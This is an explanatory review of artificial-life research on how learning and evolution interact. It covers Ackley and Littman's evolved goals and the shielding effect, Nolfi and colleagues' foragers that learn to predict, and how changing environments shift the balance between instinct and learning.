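Population survival is also a doubtful measure of how good the agents' behaviour is. Kelly recounts that Ackley once edited the genes of well-adapted agents by hand so they would use resources they had ignored. Individually, the edited agents did better than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and Ackley thought they would not last more than 300 generations. Kelly gives no measurements or cause, though agents that are very good at finding plants might eat them faster than the plants grow back. Selection favours agents that leave more offspring, even if the population dies out sooner as a result. Some populations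 that evolved without learning might therefore have contained better foragers than their extinction times suggest.

Goals are not always easier to specify than actions. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function predicts how much reward will follow. *Approximating a Policy Can be Easier Than Approximating a Value Function* (Anderson, 2000) argues that the policy is sometimes simpler to represent. An agent can choose well if its value function ranks the possible actions correctly, and the choice requires no further accuracy. Ackley and Littman's evaluation network is simpler than a value function because it doesn't have to predict anything. Its score only has to rise when the agent's situation improves. Anderson's argument therefore doesn't contradict their result, but whether goals are easier to specify than actions has to be checked for each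 task.

Their world also makes good goals unusually simple, because an agent that eats enough has the energy to reproduce. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that decided when to have offspring. When these agents learned from a reward based on energy, they lost interest in mating. Agents need energy to survive, but a well-fed agent that never mates passes on no genes. In such a world, an inherited goal has to reward both eating and mating, and fewer random genomes would contain one that does.

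## What became of the inherited goals once good behaviour was innate?

Ackley and Littman followed one population for millions of time steps. Once its agents were apparently born ready to approach food, the genes that made them value food began to decay. Mutations in those genes no longer did much harm, so selection stopped removing them, an effect Ackley and Littman called shielding. But the agents kept learning from their inherited goals all their lives, and a decayed goal can spoil behaviour that was good at birth. Shielding was part of Ackley and Littman's explanation of how this population eventually died out.

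### One population, nine million steps

Ackley and Littman stopped every run at a million steps when they compared the five versions. For the case study, they let one successful population that combined evolution and learning run longer.

Mitchell says this run lasted almost nine million generations, but almost certainly meant time steps. The other runs had a limit set in time steps, and Mitchell also dates the main event of this run in time steps. The computers of the day were also far too slow to run that many generations. Kelly (1990), in *Perpetual Novelty*, a report on the conference where Ackley presented the world, says Ackley's computer ran up to 300 generations in a whole night. At 300 generations a night, nine million would take 82 years.

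The run in Ackley's world lasted nine million steps, which is 360 times the 25,000-step lifespan of the most successful agents. Most agents presumably died sooner, and parents reproduced before the end of their lives, so the run covered more than 360 generations. The exact number depends on how old the parents were when they reproduced.

### Finding the genes that mattered

Ackley and Littman borrowed a method from biology called functional constraints to find out what selection was preserving. Mutations occur equally often in all parts of the genome. A mutation that makes agents starve disappears because they leave few offspring, but one that makes no difference may spread by chance. Over many generations, the genes that matter therefore stay nearly the same while the useless ones keep changing.

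The method needs a baseline, the speed at which a useless gene changes, so Ackley and Littman inserted some genes that coded for nothing. Suppose a population has 100 agents, and mutation alters a given bit in one birth out of 1,000. A new mutation of that bit then appears once every ten generations. Without selection, each of the 100 copies has the same chance of becoming the ancestor of all later copies, so the mutation has one chance in 100 of taking over. On average, a takeover therefore happens once in 1,000 generations, which is the mutation rate. Population size doesn't affect this result, because with 200 agents mutations would appear twice as often but each would have half the chance of taking over. If three-quarters of the mutations in some gene are harmful enough for selection to remove them, that gene changes at a quarter of the baseline speed.

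Ackley and Littman compared the inserted genes with two groups of genes concerned with food. The action genes set how an agent moves when it sees a plant, and the evaluation genes set how good or bad the agent rates having a plant nearby. Over the whole run, the inserted genes changed fastest and the action genes slowest, with the evaluation genes in between. Both groups of food genes were therefore useful to the agents, but selection preserved the behaviour more strictly than the goal.

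The evaluation genes changed least during the first 600,000 steps, and the action genes became the most stable only after that. Those early steps are about a fifteenth of the run, so they barely affect the overall averages.

### Was it a Baldwin effect?

Ackley and Littman thought the inherited goals mattered less once good behaviour was innate. On their reading, the first agents could learn to approach food only if they inherited the goal that "being near food is good", so a mutation that damaged this goal was deadly. Learning kept the population going until later agents inherited the behaviour itself. Damage to the action genes then became more serious than damage to the goal.

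Mitchell finds this a more convincing demonstration than Hinton and Nowlan's because the genes are further removed from what they produce. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, fitness depends directly on the alleles. Here the genes specify weights, the weights produce movements, and the movements lead to meals or accidents. This is an improvement, but the gap between genes and behaviour is smaller than those steps suggest. Learning and mutation change the same 56 action weights, so the genes can specify more or less any behaviour that an agent can learn. This world therefore still favours genetic assimilation by Mayley's condition, which requires behaviours that are close together in learning to be close together in mutation too.

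The rates of change can also be interpreted differently. A gene can change quickly because nothing depends on it or because selection is improving it. Early on, the action genes may have changed quickly for the second reason, then slowed once they reached a good setting. That would still be the second phase of the Baldwin effect, but the 600,000-step mark would then be when the improvement ended rather than when learning stopped being essential. This interpretation also wouldn't explain why the evaluation genes became more variable.

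The choice of population also matters, because most populations died out early and one that lasts a million steps probably had useful goals near the start, if only by luck. Its evaluation genes had little room to improve and plenty of room to get worse, while its action genes could still improve a great deal. A similar reversal might be common among survivors, but one surviving population isn't enough to tell.

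Chance is harder to rule out, because all the genes sit on one string, and when one agent's descendants take over, they spread every mutation that agent carried. If the original inputs were laid out as in Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's rebuilt world, only four evaluation weights (16 bits) and eight action weights (32 bits) concern plants. A few takeovers could shift the rates of such small groups. The agents also changed their world by eating the plants, so a liking for plants may have mattered more at some times than at others.

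The comparison of the five versions gives some support to the idea that learning helped the behaviour become innate, rather than merely coming before it. Most populations that evolved without learning died out so early that few could have lasted the hundreds of thousands of steps that the change apparently took. Baldwin had this connection in mind, with learning keeping a population alive long enough for the behaviour to evolve. To check that the behaviour really became innate, a researcher could take genomes from before and after step 600,000, switch off learning, and count how many plants the agents find. Anyone could try this with Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's open code, though the runs would have to be at least 300 times as long as theirs.

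### How shielding works

Suppose a mutation gives an agent a dislike of plants. What happens next depends on how the agent behaves at birth.

| Behaviour at birth | Inherited goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moves haphazardly | Likes plants | Learns to approach them, if it doesn't starve first |
| Moves haphazardly | Dislikes plants | Learns to avoid them and starves |
| Approaches plants | Likes plants | Eats from the start and goes on eating |
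| Approaches plants | Dislikes plants | Eats at first, but learning wears the behaviour away |

In the top half of the table, the agent's survival depends on its goal. In the bottom half, both agents eat, and the one with the wrong goal is worse off only to the extent that learning spoils its behaviour before it reproduces. The innate behaviour has shielded the goal from selection. This reverses the hiding effect, in which learning weakens selection on the genes for behaviour.

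The agent in the bottom row may do well for some time. Suppose it has an evaluation weight of −1 on each plant input and zero on everything else, and it sees a plant three cells to the east. In the rebuilt world its score is −0.67. It steps east, as it was born to do, and the score falls to −0.83, so the program makes that step less likely in future. The next step lowers the score to −1 and is punished too. Then the agent eats the plant, which vanishes from view, and the program rewards the bite because the score has jumped to 0.

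Each meal brings two punishments for approaching and one reward for eating, and the inherited habit may survive several meals. One plant gives the agent enough energy to reproduce, so it can have a child after its first meal. The child inherits the original action weights, so it starts life by walking up to plants, but it also inherits the dislike of them.

Whether such a goal spreads depends on how much it harms reproduction and on the size of the population. Harvey's quantity 2sN, where s is the fraction of offspring lost and N is the population size, gives a rough measure of how strongly selection acts against it. If a dislike of plants reduces an agent's offspring by 20%, then in a population of 100 the quantity is 40, and selection will almost certainly remove the gene. If good innate behaviour reduces the loss to 0.2%, the quantity is 0.4, and whether the gene spreads depends on chance.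 Mutations then accumulate, and most of them make the goal worse. If each of the four plant weights were equally likely to end up positive or negative, only one agent in 16 would still like plants on all four sides.

The measured decay didn't go that far. Over the whole run, the evaluation genes for food changed more slowly than the genes that coded for nothing, so selection still gave them some protection. A changed bit also doesn't always mean a changed goal. Each weight takes four bits, and in an ordinary binary code, flipping the highest bit moves the weight eight times as far as flipping the lowest. A plant weight that drifts from +3 to +2 still makes the agent like plants. The rates show that the goals were freer to vary, but they can't show how often a liking turned into a dislike, or how many fewer offspring agents had as a result.

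Shielding should also be self-limiting. As goals get worse, learning spoils behaviour sooner, so agents with bad goals leave fewer offspring and selection on the goals returns. The population would then settle at a level of decay it can tolerate.

The decay is dangerous in this world because agents can't easily stop learning. The original genome encodes only the weights of the two networks, so it has no gene for the learning rate. Watson and Wiles's networks had one, and their learning rate fell once the networks responded well at birth. An agent in Ackley and Littman's world could avoid learning only by inheriting an evaluation network that gives every situation the same score, which requires nearly all of its 28 weights to be close to zero. Random mutation is very unlikely to produce that. It typically produces a goal that is wrong in some direction, and the agent learns from it until it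 dies.

Griffioen and colleagues saw learning do this sort of damage when a reward based on energy made their agents lose interest in mating. They fixed this by adding a reward for mating itself. The case isn't evidence for shielding, because the programmers had chosen the faulty reward and no gene had drifted. But it makes the last step more believable, since it shows that a learner with an incomplete goal can lose a behaviour its population depends on.

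### Why did the population die out?

In Ackley and Littman's explanation, learning guided by sound goals kept the population alive while good behaviour became innate. Once it was innate, selection no longer kept the goals sound.

This can end in extinction only if something overcomes the limit on decay. One possibility is what biologists call a mutational meltdown. Worse goals shrink the population, which gives chance more influence relative to selection, so still worse goals can spread. Another is a sudden change that the innate behaviour can't cope with, such as a shortage of plants or a surge of carnivores. Agents might learn to survive the change if their goals were sound, but decayed goals would lead them to learn the wrong thing.

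But a small population in a world full of accidents will die out sooner or later whatever its genes are like, and we can't tell these causes apart from one extinction. The timing isn't clear evidence that the population died because shielding let its goals decay, either. The evaluation genes stopped being the most stable group after about 600,000 steps, and the population lived for more than eight million steps after that.

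Good foraging might also be part of the trouble, judging by an anecdote about agents that Ackley edited by hand, which did better individually but formed smaller populations. Kelly told the story twice. *Out of Control* contains the forecast that these agents would not last more than 300 generations, but in the 1990 conference report Ackley felt only that they might not last if he ran the world for longer than that. Since 300 generations took about one night to compute, the figure looks more like the length of Ackley's runs than a forecast of when the agents would disappear. They did not die out in either version.

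This result comes from a conference talk, without population counts or the number of runs. That is far too little to support Kelly's claim that it was the first testable proof that what is best for an individual isn't always best for its species. But if better foraging can shrink a population, the long-lived population might have declined even with its goals intact.

Ackley's editing also suggests a way to test the explanation. A researcher could take genomes from shortly before the extinction, replace only their evaluation genes with those from the first 600,000 steps, and start many populations from both the edited and unedited genomes in the same world. If the decayed goals caused the extinction, the populations with the earlier goals should last longer.

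## Can learning one task help a population evolve to do another?

In one well-known simulation, learning a second task improved the average agent but not the best one. Ackley and Littman's agents had learned from an inherited standard of what was good for them, and could starve if it was wrong. The agents in Nolfi, Elman and Parisi's *Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks* (1994) learned without such a standard. They reproduced according to how much food they ate, but during their lives they learned only to predict what they would sense next. This learning didn't reward eating, yet it helped them eat more, and researchers have proposed three explanations.

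### Foragers that learn to predict

The world is a 10-by-10 grid with ten pieces of food scattered at random. An agent eats a piece by stepping on it, and the program puts out new food every 50 actions.

*Learning and Evolution* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1999) describes the agent's neural network. Two inputs give the distance and angle of the nearest food. Two more give the move the agent is about to make, as a two-digit code for turning right, turning left, stepping forward or standing still. These four inputs feed seven hidden units, which feed four outputs. Two outputs determine the next move, and the other two predict where the nearest food will be after the move given in the input.

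Suppose the food is three cells straight ahead. If the agent is about to step forward, the correct prediction is two cells, straight ahead. If it is about to turn right, the correct prediction is three cells, 90 degrees to the left. After the agent moves, its sensors provide the right answer. The program then corrects the network by backpropagation, which traces the error back through the network and adjusts the weights that contributed to it.

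Backpropagation changes the weights from the inputs to the hidden units and from the hidden units to the prediction outputs. The weights from the hidden units to the move outputs stay fixed throughout the agent's life. But both pairs of outputs depend on the same hidden units, so learning to predict also changes how the agent moves. Learning can affect how much the agent eats only through this side effect.

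Each population has 100 agents, which live for 5,000 actions. The 20 that eat the most leave five offspring each. An offspring starts with the weights its parent was born with, without the changes the parent learned. The program then adds a random amount between −1 and 1 to each of five randomly chosen weights, out of about 56.

Nolfi and colleagues ran simulations of populations that learned and populations that did not, ten times each. The average agent ate more in the learning populations, and the difference was statistically significant from generation 25, but the best agents did no better than the best in the other populations. After the first few generations, agents also became better at finding food during their lives as they learned to predict.

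Carse and Oreland (2000), in *A Note on Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks*, rebuilt the simulation and found the same pattern in 20 runs of 50 generations. They made 2,000 mutated copies of the best agent from each final population. The copies ate 406 pieces of food on average in the populations with learning and 351 in those without, a gain of 16 per cent. The best agents themselves ate 646 pieces with learning and 674 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

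Nolfi and colleagues also found that later generations predicted no better at birth than the first, but learned to predict better from the same amount of experience. Selection never acted directly on prediction, so the ability to learn it must have come with the weights that made agents good at finding food.

### Two landscapes over the same weights

Nolfi and colleagues explained the result with two landscapes. One shows how much food an agent would find with each possible set of starting weights, and the other shows how well it would predict. Learning moves an agent uphill on the prediction landscape during its life. Whether it also moves uphill on the food landscape depends on where it starts.

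Two agents that would each eat 400 pieces of food with fixed weights can fare differently once they learn to predict. If the weight changes that improve one agent's predictions also make it turn towards food more reliably, it might eat 500 pieces, while the other might eat 300 because its changes make it turn less reliably. The first agent then leaves more offspring, although both foraged equally well at birth. Over generations, the population gathers in regions of weight space where better prediction brings better foraging. Nolfi and colleagues called this match between the prediction and foraging landscapes dynamic correlation.

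The match doesn't have to last an agent's whole life. Nolfi and Floreano report that foraging got slightly worse again late in life, while the agents were still learning. Selection acts on the total an agent eats over its lifetime, so it favours a starting point from which learning moves the agent into a region where it forages well and keeps it there for most of its life, even if it eventually leaves.

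Nolfi and Floreano also report that learning helped even when the learned task had no apparent connection with finding food. A network with dozens of weights probably has some sets of starting weights from which learning almost any task happens to improve foraging, and selection can find them. This would explain the result.

In 1996 Parisi and Nolfi added a second argument. An agent's offspring start close to where the agent started, because mutation moves them only a short way. A learning agent visits some of the nearby points during its life, so the food it eats partly reflects how good those points are. Selection can then favour parents whose offspring are likely to do well. They wrote that learning allows evolution "to look into the future". Learning gives only limited information about the offspring, though, because backpropagation takes an agent along one path and mutation can send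 its offspring in any direction.

### Harvey's explanation

Harvey, who had earlier explained the persistent question marks in Hinton and Nowlan's model, thought evolution might have little to do with the effect. Selection in this simulation is so strict that one top agent can have five descendants in the next generation and 25 in the one after that, and its descendants can fill the whole population in the third. Most agents are therefore near-copies of one good agent, with a few weights disturbed by mutation. Harvey proposed that learning almost anything tends to move the disturbed weights part of the way back toward their original values.

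The reason is geometrical. Suppose you are standing on a straight road to a distant town, and someone pushes you sideways into a field. If you then walk straight towards the town, your first steps take you slightly closer to your original spot. If the push had been along the road towards the town, every step would take you further from that spot. In Harvey's argument, the original spot is the good agent's weights, the push is mutation, and the town is the set of weights that learning leads to.

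Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, calculated how often a random push has this result. If the town is ten times as far away as the length of the push, the chance that the first steps bring the walker closer to where the push began is 53 per cent on a flat map, which is equivalent to a network with two weights. The chance rises to about 84 per cent with 100 weights and more than 99.9 per cent with 1,000, because in a space with many dimensions nearly every random push is almost exactly sideways to the direction of the town.

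Harvey and Stone tested whether learning one task improves performance on another, using a network with about 2,000 weights. They trained it on 100 pairs of patterns, disturbed its weights at random and then trained it on five new pairs. After one round of the new training, performance on the old pairs had improved in 248 of 380 runs (65 per cent), and it was still better in more than half the runs after 50 rounds. When they disturbed the weights by training on other patterns instead, 63 per cent of runs improved at first, but after the fifth round fewer than half were better than before. So the effect exists, but it is much less reliable than the geometry predicts, since improvement should be almost certain with so many weights. Harvey and Stone attribute the difference to their simplifying assumptions, such as learning that moves in a straight line.

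They counted how many runs improved, but not by how much, and the geometry allows the improvement to be tiny. If the walker is pushed sideways and the town is ten times as far away as the push was long, the walker never gets closer to the original spot than 99.5 per cent of the length of the push. If the town is only as far away as the push was long, the figure is 71 per cent. Learning an unrelated task can therefore undo much of a mutation only if the distance to the weights it leads to is not much greater than the size of the mutation.

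In 1997 Harvey reproduced the original pattern without neural networks. Each agent was a list of 50 numbers. Learning moved the list part of the way towards a second list, unrelated to the target, and the agent's fitness depended on how close its list then was to the target. Learning again raised average fitness.

Learning brings mutants closer to their unmutated relatives because it moves both towards the same point. If it covers a fifth of the distance to the unrelated list, two agents that start ten units apart end up eight units apart. Selection can also compensate for this movement by favouring agents that start slightly beyond the target, so that learning brings them back to it. The average mutant then misses the target by a fifth less, while the best agents, which can reach it with or without learning, gain nothing. But this depends on selection favouring starting points that suit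 the learning task, as Nolfi and colleagues had proposed, so the two explanations work together in this simple model.

### Testing the explanations

But Harvey had made a stronger prediction, that any network good at finding food, no matter how it had become good, would recover from mutation in the same way when it learned to predict. On Nolfi and colleagues' account, learning should help only agents whose ancestors also learned, because only their starting weights have evolved to suit learning.

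Nolfi (1999), in *How learning and evolution interact*, replied to Harvey with new data. As Nolfi and Floreano describe the test, it gave the ability to learn to agents from populations that had evolved without it. These agents carried mutations like any others, so on Harvey's account learning should have helped them, but it made them significantly worse at finding food. Nolfi concluded that only an interaction between learning and evolution could explain the original result.

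Carse and Oreland repeated this test with the best agents from their 20 runs of each kind. The table gives the average number of pieces eaten.

| How the population evolved | How they tested its best agents | Best agents | Their mutated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without learning | Without learning | 674 | 351 |
| Without learning | With learning | 242 | 192 |
| With learning | Without learning | 490 | 315 |
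| With learning | With learning | 646 | 406 |

Learning to predict harmed agents that had evolved without learning, the opposite of what Harvey expected. Their mutated copies ate 351 pieces of food without learning but only 192 with it. Agents that evolved with learning had come to depend on it. Without it, the best of them ate 490 pieces instead of 646.

Carse and Oreland also gave mutated copies of these learners a slightly different task, predicting the angle of the food measured anticlockwise instead of clockwise. The copies became worse at finding food, which is evidence against the idea that learning almost anything helps to undo mutations.

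So evolution had clearly found starting weights that suited the learning task, but Carse and Oreland doubted that this explained the higher average. In each generation, they also measured the average fitness of the 20 parents, which is what the offspring's average would be without mutation. The parents' average was almost the same in both kinds of population, so learning had not led evolution to better agents. Its advantage appeared only after mutation.

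The table is still evidence against Harvey's explanation. If learning repaired the damage from mutation, it should help mutated agents more than unmutated ones. In the populations that evolved with learning, it added 156 pieces to what the best agents ate and only 91 to what their mutated copies ate. Mutation reduced the amount these agents ate by 37 per cent when they could learn and 36 per cent when they couldn't, compared with 48 per cent for agents that had evolved and lived without learning. These percentages are rough because individual agents varied a lot, but they suggest that the learners' descendants withstood mutation better because of the weights they inherited rather than anything they learned afterwards.

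### Agents on the edge of a cliff

Carse and Oreland's own explanation depends on how the network chooses a move. Each move output is a number between 0 and 1, which the program rounds to 0 or 1. Outputs of 0.51 and 0.49 become 1 and 0, which means turn left. If a small change in the weights makes them 0.49 and 0.51, the agent turns right. The food landscape is therefore full of cliffs, where a tiny change in the weights produces completely different behaviour.

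Some agents eat well but would eat much less if their weights changed slightly. If such an agent doesn't learn, its weights stay fixed and it leaves five offspring, but mutation makes many of them eat much less. If it does learn, its own weights are likely to change enough that it eats less and leaves no offspring. Selection among learners therefore favours agents whose outputs are further from 0.5, and their offspring withstand mutation better.

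To check this, Carse and Oreland measured how far the move outputs were from 0.5 at every step of an agent's life. The distance averaged about 0.24 for the best agents that evolved with learning and 0.21 for those that evolved without it, a small but statistically significant difference. Among the agents that evolved without learning, those whose outputs stayed further from 0.5 lost much less food to mutation (a correlation of −0.89). The correlation was weaker, at −0.60, for agents that evolved with learning.

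This is the best explanation so far for the higher average in this simulation. It is also closer to Parisi and Nolfi's 1996 argument than Carse and Oreland suggest, since in both, learning exposes a parent to changes like those its offspring will undergo. But the evidence is a correlation, and Carse and Oreland call their results early. A direct test would be to remove the rounding, for example by letting the outputs set a speed and a turning angle, and see whether the advantage of learning disappears. If Carse and Oreland are right, learning should also matter less at a lower mutation rate, because mutations would push fewer offspring over the cliffs.

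Harvey's mechanism may still work elsewhere. In *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours*, Stone (2007) evolved populations of 1,000 simple networks that had to give the right responses to 20 inputs. Each network learned only ten of the responses during its life, but its fitness depended on all 20. Learning the ten usually improved the other ten, and these populations evolved the skill faster than populations that couldn't learn or in which learning had no such benefit. In Stone's simulations, the two tasks are halves of one skill, and a single set of weights performs both perfectly, so learning one half always brings a network closer to those weights. In Nolfi and colleagues' world, the best weights for predicting may be far from the best weights for finding food.

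### Robots in a continuous world

*Learning and Evolution in a Continuous Environment*, a student project by Nayak and Fox, describes a similar experiment with simulated robots that moved freely instead of from cell to cell. Each robot lived for three minutes in a round arena about eight metres across, collecting pucks that represented food. One population of 20 robots learned to predict its next sensor readings, and another did not learn. Both evolved for 50 generations.

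Over the whole run, there was no significant difference in the average number of pucks collected. The learners were slightly ahead for the first 40 generations. Then the robots that didn't learn began to steer towards pucks instead of driving in circles, and in the last ten generations they collected about 7.3 pucks on average, compared with 4.6 for the learners. (The paper attaches these two figures to the wrong populations, but its text and graph make clear which was ahead.)

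If reliable, this result would support Carse and Oreland, because the robots' movements were continuous and had no rounding to create cliffs. But Nayak and Fox ran each population only once, and the software crashed every 10 to 15 hours, so they had to restart from saved weights. One lucky mutation in one population could account for the late difference. Their statistical tests don't rule this out, because they treat the generations of a single run as independent samples. The robots also differed from the original agents in their networks, sensors and mutation rate, so even a reliable result would not show which change mattered.

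One of their robots shows that prediction can improve while foraging fails. The best robot of generation 30 in the population that evolved without learning got stuck against a wall when they tested it with learning switched on. Its prediction error dropped sharply because its sensor readings stopped changing, but it couldn't collect any pucks while it was stuck.

### Why the learned part stayed learned

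When Nayak and Fox tested the best robot from each final population, each did much better in the conditions it had evolved in. Two robots are weak evidence, but the result agrees with Carse and Oreland's table, where the best learners ate about a quarter less if they couldn't learn. The Baldwin effect should reduce this dependence on learning over time, since an agent that forages well from birth eats more early in life. Nolfi and Floreano report that it did not, or not completely.

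They suggest two reasons, which correspond to Mayley's two conditions for genetic assimilation. First, evolved agents reached their best performance very early in life, so having to learn reduced their fitness only slightly. Second, backpropagation changes many weights in a coordinated way, while mutation changes five at random, so a set of weights that learning reaches in a few steps may take many mutations to reach.

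## How does a changing environment shift the balance between instinct and learning?

In most of the simulations so far, the right behaviour stays the same for the whole run, so evolution has time to make learned behaviour innate. If the right behaviour changes, an instinct can go out of date. But change can also make learning useless, because what an organism learns only helps if it is still true the next time the organism needs it.

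The biologist David Stephens separated these two effects in *Change, Regularity, and Value in the Evolution of Animal Learning* (1991). According to *On the Evolution of Learning*, Stephens concluded that learning is advantageous when conditions change between generations but stay regular within each generation.

Four versions of the goats' hillside show why. Suppose each goat eats ten meals in its life, choosing each time between a red plant and a blue one. At every meal, one plant is mildly poisonous, and eating either reveals which. Some goats avoid the red plant from birth and never learn. The others choose their first meal at random and then avoid whichever plant was poisonous at the previous meal. The table gives the average number of good meals in a lifetime.

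| Which plant is poisonous | Inborn aversion to red | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Always the red one | 10 | 9.5 |
| The same one for a whole generation, chosen by coin toss | 5 | 9.5 |
| A new coin toss at every meal | 5 | 5 |
| The red one at 80% of meals, in every generation | 8 | 6.6 |

Learning does better than instinct only in the second row. In the last row, learners do badly because they react to every exception. A learner that instead kept count of all its meals would come close to eight but wouldn't beat the instinct.

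The average of five in the second row comes from ten good meals in some generations and none in others, so a herd in which every goat has the same instinct might not survive its first bad generation.

The balance also depends on how fast the environment changes. If the coin toss happened only once in 10,000 generations, selection could replace the old aversion each time, and the first row would nearly always apply. Learning has a lasting advantage only if conditions change too fast for selection to keep up, but slowly enough that what an individual learns stays valid for its lifetime.

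### What has to stay the same

A learner needs something constant to learn from, even in a changing world. The goats can learn from illness, which is bad in every generation, whatever the poisonous plant looks like.

Todd and Miller (1991), in *Exploring Adaptive Agency II*, simulated creatures that had to tell food from poison by smell and colour. Food smelled the same in every generation, but the creatures often misperceived the smell. They saw colours clearly, but the colour of food varied between lifetimes. A creature with an inborn response to the smell could use it to learn which colour meant food in its lifetime. This kind of learning evolved most readily when the smell was moderately reliable.

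A rough calculation shows why. If a creature that relies on smell alone chooses correctly with probability p, learning the colour can add at most 1 − p. How quickly it can learn the colour depends on how much better smell is than guessing, which is 2p − 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The product, (1 − p)(2p − 1), is a crude measure of how strongly selection favours learning. It is 0.045 when smell is right 55 per cent of the time, 0.125 at 75 per cent and 0.045 again at 95 per cent. The value is low at 55 per cent because smell gives the creature almost nothing to learn from, and at 95 per cent because learning can add almost nothing to what smell already provides.

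In *The Evolution of Learning*, Chalmers (1990) studied how varied the world must be before evolution produces a general ability to learn. The genomes encoded only a rule for changing a network's weights, not any behaviour. Each rule trained networks with random starting weights on a set of simple classification tasks, with ten passes through the examples. The rule's fitness was the networks' average accuracy afterwards.

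Rules evolved on a single task scored 89.7 per cent on that task but only 53 per cent on new ones, where guessing would score 50. Rules evolved on about ten tasks did nearly as well on new tasks as on the original ones. With 20 tasks, they scored 92.3 per cent on the original tasks and 91.9 per cent on new ones.

The rules that evolved on one task changed each network's weights during its life, but always towards the same answer. Chalmers compares this to the development of an innate capacity. So a network's weights can change without the network learning anything about its own surroundings.

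The experiment shows only that a general learning rule needed a varied environment to evolve, and the number ten is specific to these tasks. It doesn't show when evolution favors learning over instinct, because the genome couldn't store starting weights and no network could do a task at birth.

### Robots born into light or dark

*Learning to Adapt to Changing Environments in Evolving Neural Networks* (Nolfi and Parisi, 1996) describes a simulation in which evolution could produce either instinct or learning. Small two-wheeled robots had to find an invisible target in an arena of 60 by 20 centimetres. The arena's walls alternated between dark and bright from one generation to the next. The robots' infrared sensors respond to a bright wall from six centimetres away, but to a dark one only from about one centimetre.

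To search the whole arena, a robot has to get close to the walls without hitting them. It should turn at the faintest signal if the walls are dark, but only at a strong one if they are bright. Dark and bright walls alternate predictably from one generation to the next, but the genome contains no record of the generation, so a newborn robot has no information about which kind of arena it is in.

Each robot's network has four inputs and two pairs of outputs. One pair drives the wheels, and the other, the teaching outputs, supplies target values. Learning adjusts the driving weights to move the wheel outputs towards those targets. Robots inherit both the driving weights and the teaching weights, but the teaching weights stay fixed for life. The teaching outputs guide learning as the evaluation network does in Ackley and Littman's agents, except that they specify a movement instead of scoring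 a situation.

The robots that learned did better than robots with fixed weights, and they did better in the kind of arena where they had learned than in the other kind. At birth, however, they performed worse than the robots that had evolved without learning, so they had not inherited a good general strategy that learning then refined.

Nolfi and Floreano describe tests of what the robots had inherited. Robots with random driving weights never became good at searching, even though their teaching weights were intact. When the teaching weights were random, learning destroyed whatever ability the robots had at birth. The robots also performed worse when they steered by their teaching outputs. The two sets of weights worked only in combination, and Nolfi and Floreano call the result a predisposition to learn.

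Part of that predisposition was an inherited way of moving. In one comparison, average sensor activity was 0.11 among dark walls and 0.24 among bright ones. Because of this difference, the same teaching weights could produce different lessons in the two arenas. From birth, the robots that had evolved with learning moved in ways that made their sensor readings differ more between the arenas than the other robots' readings did, which helped them collect the evidence they would need.

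It is unclear how easily this result can be reproduced. *An Examination of Hypotheses Regarding Learning and Evolution* (Cosgrove-Davies and Wootters, 2008), a student project, repeated the experiment with a different simulated robot. In the version closest to the original, learning brought no significant benefit, and the learners behaved more and more erratically as they aged. But the robots could do almost nothing in the dark until the students extended the sensors' range, and each generation had half as many robots as in the original. The students suspected that their settings caused the failure, so it is weak evidence against the original finding.

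An instinct can cope with a changing world if it is conditional, such as "bury food in summer", and the animal can sense the condition. A robot with a sensor for wall colour, for example, might not have needed to learn. Robinson and Bullinaria tested this idea in *Neuroevolution of Auto-Teaching Architectures*, using foragers whose world changed during their lives. Each year had a summer with plenty of food and a winter with none, so agents had to bury food in summer and eat it later. When their inputs included the time of year and their own energy level, networks with fixed weights survived as long as networks that taught themselves.

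Robinson and Bullinaria then removed those two inputs, leaving only the position of the nearest food. Agents with fixed weights ate whatever they found and lived for about 410 days of the 600-day year. Self-teaching agents buried food at first, later switched to eating it, and lived for about 450 days. When each weight had its own evolved learning rate, agents could switch back and forth between burying and eating, and many reached the 5,000-day limit.

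These agents had very little information about the season, and evolution had tuned the teaching weights so that the single switch came at a good moment. The switch therefore looks more like an inherited timer than learning, and in this it resembles the rules that Chalmers evolved on a single task.

### A moving target

In Hinton and Nowlan's original model, the right wiring never changes. *Surviving the apocalypse*, a student project by Lynch, lets it change between generations. Organisms have ten genes instead of 20, and a population has 1,000 members. If no organism finds the right wiring in a generation, the run ends, which Lynch calls extinction. The table shows how many populations died out within 500 generations when one of the ten correct settings flipped about once in 100 generations.

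| Guesses per lifetime | Extinct without mutation | Extinct with mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 88% |
| 10 | 98% | 40% |
| 100 | 96% | 10% |

Between changes, the solution became largely innate. This genetic assimilation made the next change dangerous, because an organism born with all ten connections fixed can't adjust when one of them becomes wrong. Without mutation, lost plastic alleles never return, so even 100 guesses only delayed extinction, from an average of 102 generations to 204.

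With mutation, new plastic alleles keep appearing, and the number of guesses determines how long they last. One plastic allele lowers an organism's fitness, by Lynch's formula, by about 2 per cent if the organism has 100 guesses, 18 per cent if it has ten and two-thirds if it has two. The balance between selection and mutation, at Lynch's rate of one in 1,000, should leave about 28 organisms with a plastic allele at any given position with 100 guesses, three with ten and fewer than one with two. When the correct setting at that position flips, these few organisms can still find the new solution. The hiding effect, which kept populations from reaching a fully innate solution in the original model, here protects them against such changes.

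Learning cannot always save a population from a changing environment. When a setting flipped about once in ten generations, at least 98 per cent of populations died out, even with mutation. Populations with 100 guesses lasted 158 generations on average, compared with 24 for those with two guesses. The model is unusually harsh, since one wrong connection is as bad as ten. In Hinton and Nowlan's version, unsuccessful organisms still reproduce, so a population could recover.

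Lamarckian inheritance, in which parents pass on what they have learned, helped in Ackley and Littman's world. But when Sasaki and Tokoro compared it with Darwinian inheritance in neural networks whose environment kept changing, the Darwinian populations adapted better (*Adaptation toward Changing Environments*, 1997). Their *Adaptation under Changing Environments with Various Rates of Inheritance of Acquired Characters* (1999) varied the share of learned changes that parents pass on.

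The toy goat from the start of this report suggests one reason why inherited lessons can do harm. Its weight on the plant's smell fell from −0.2 to −1.5 when the plant made it ill. If its kid inherits the −1.5, it never tastes the plant, so it can't find out if the plant has since become harmless and nourishing. A kid that starts at −0.2 takes a bite and learns whether the plant is now good to eat.

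### When it is better not to learn

Under Stephens's rule, evolution should favor learning when conditions differ between lifetimes but stay stable within each one. Lange and Sprekeler (2020) showed in *Learning Not to Learn* that a fixed response can be better even under these conditions if learning would take up too much of the lifetime.

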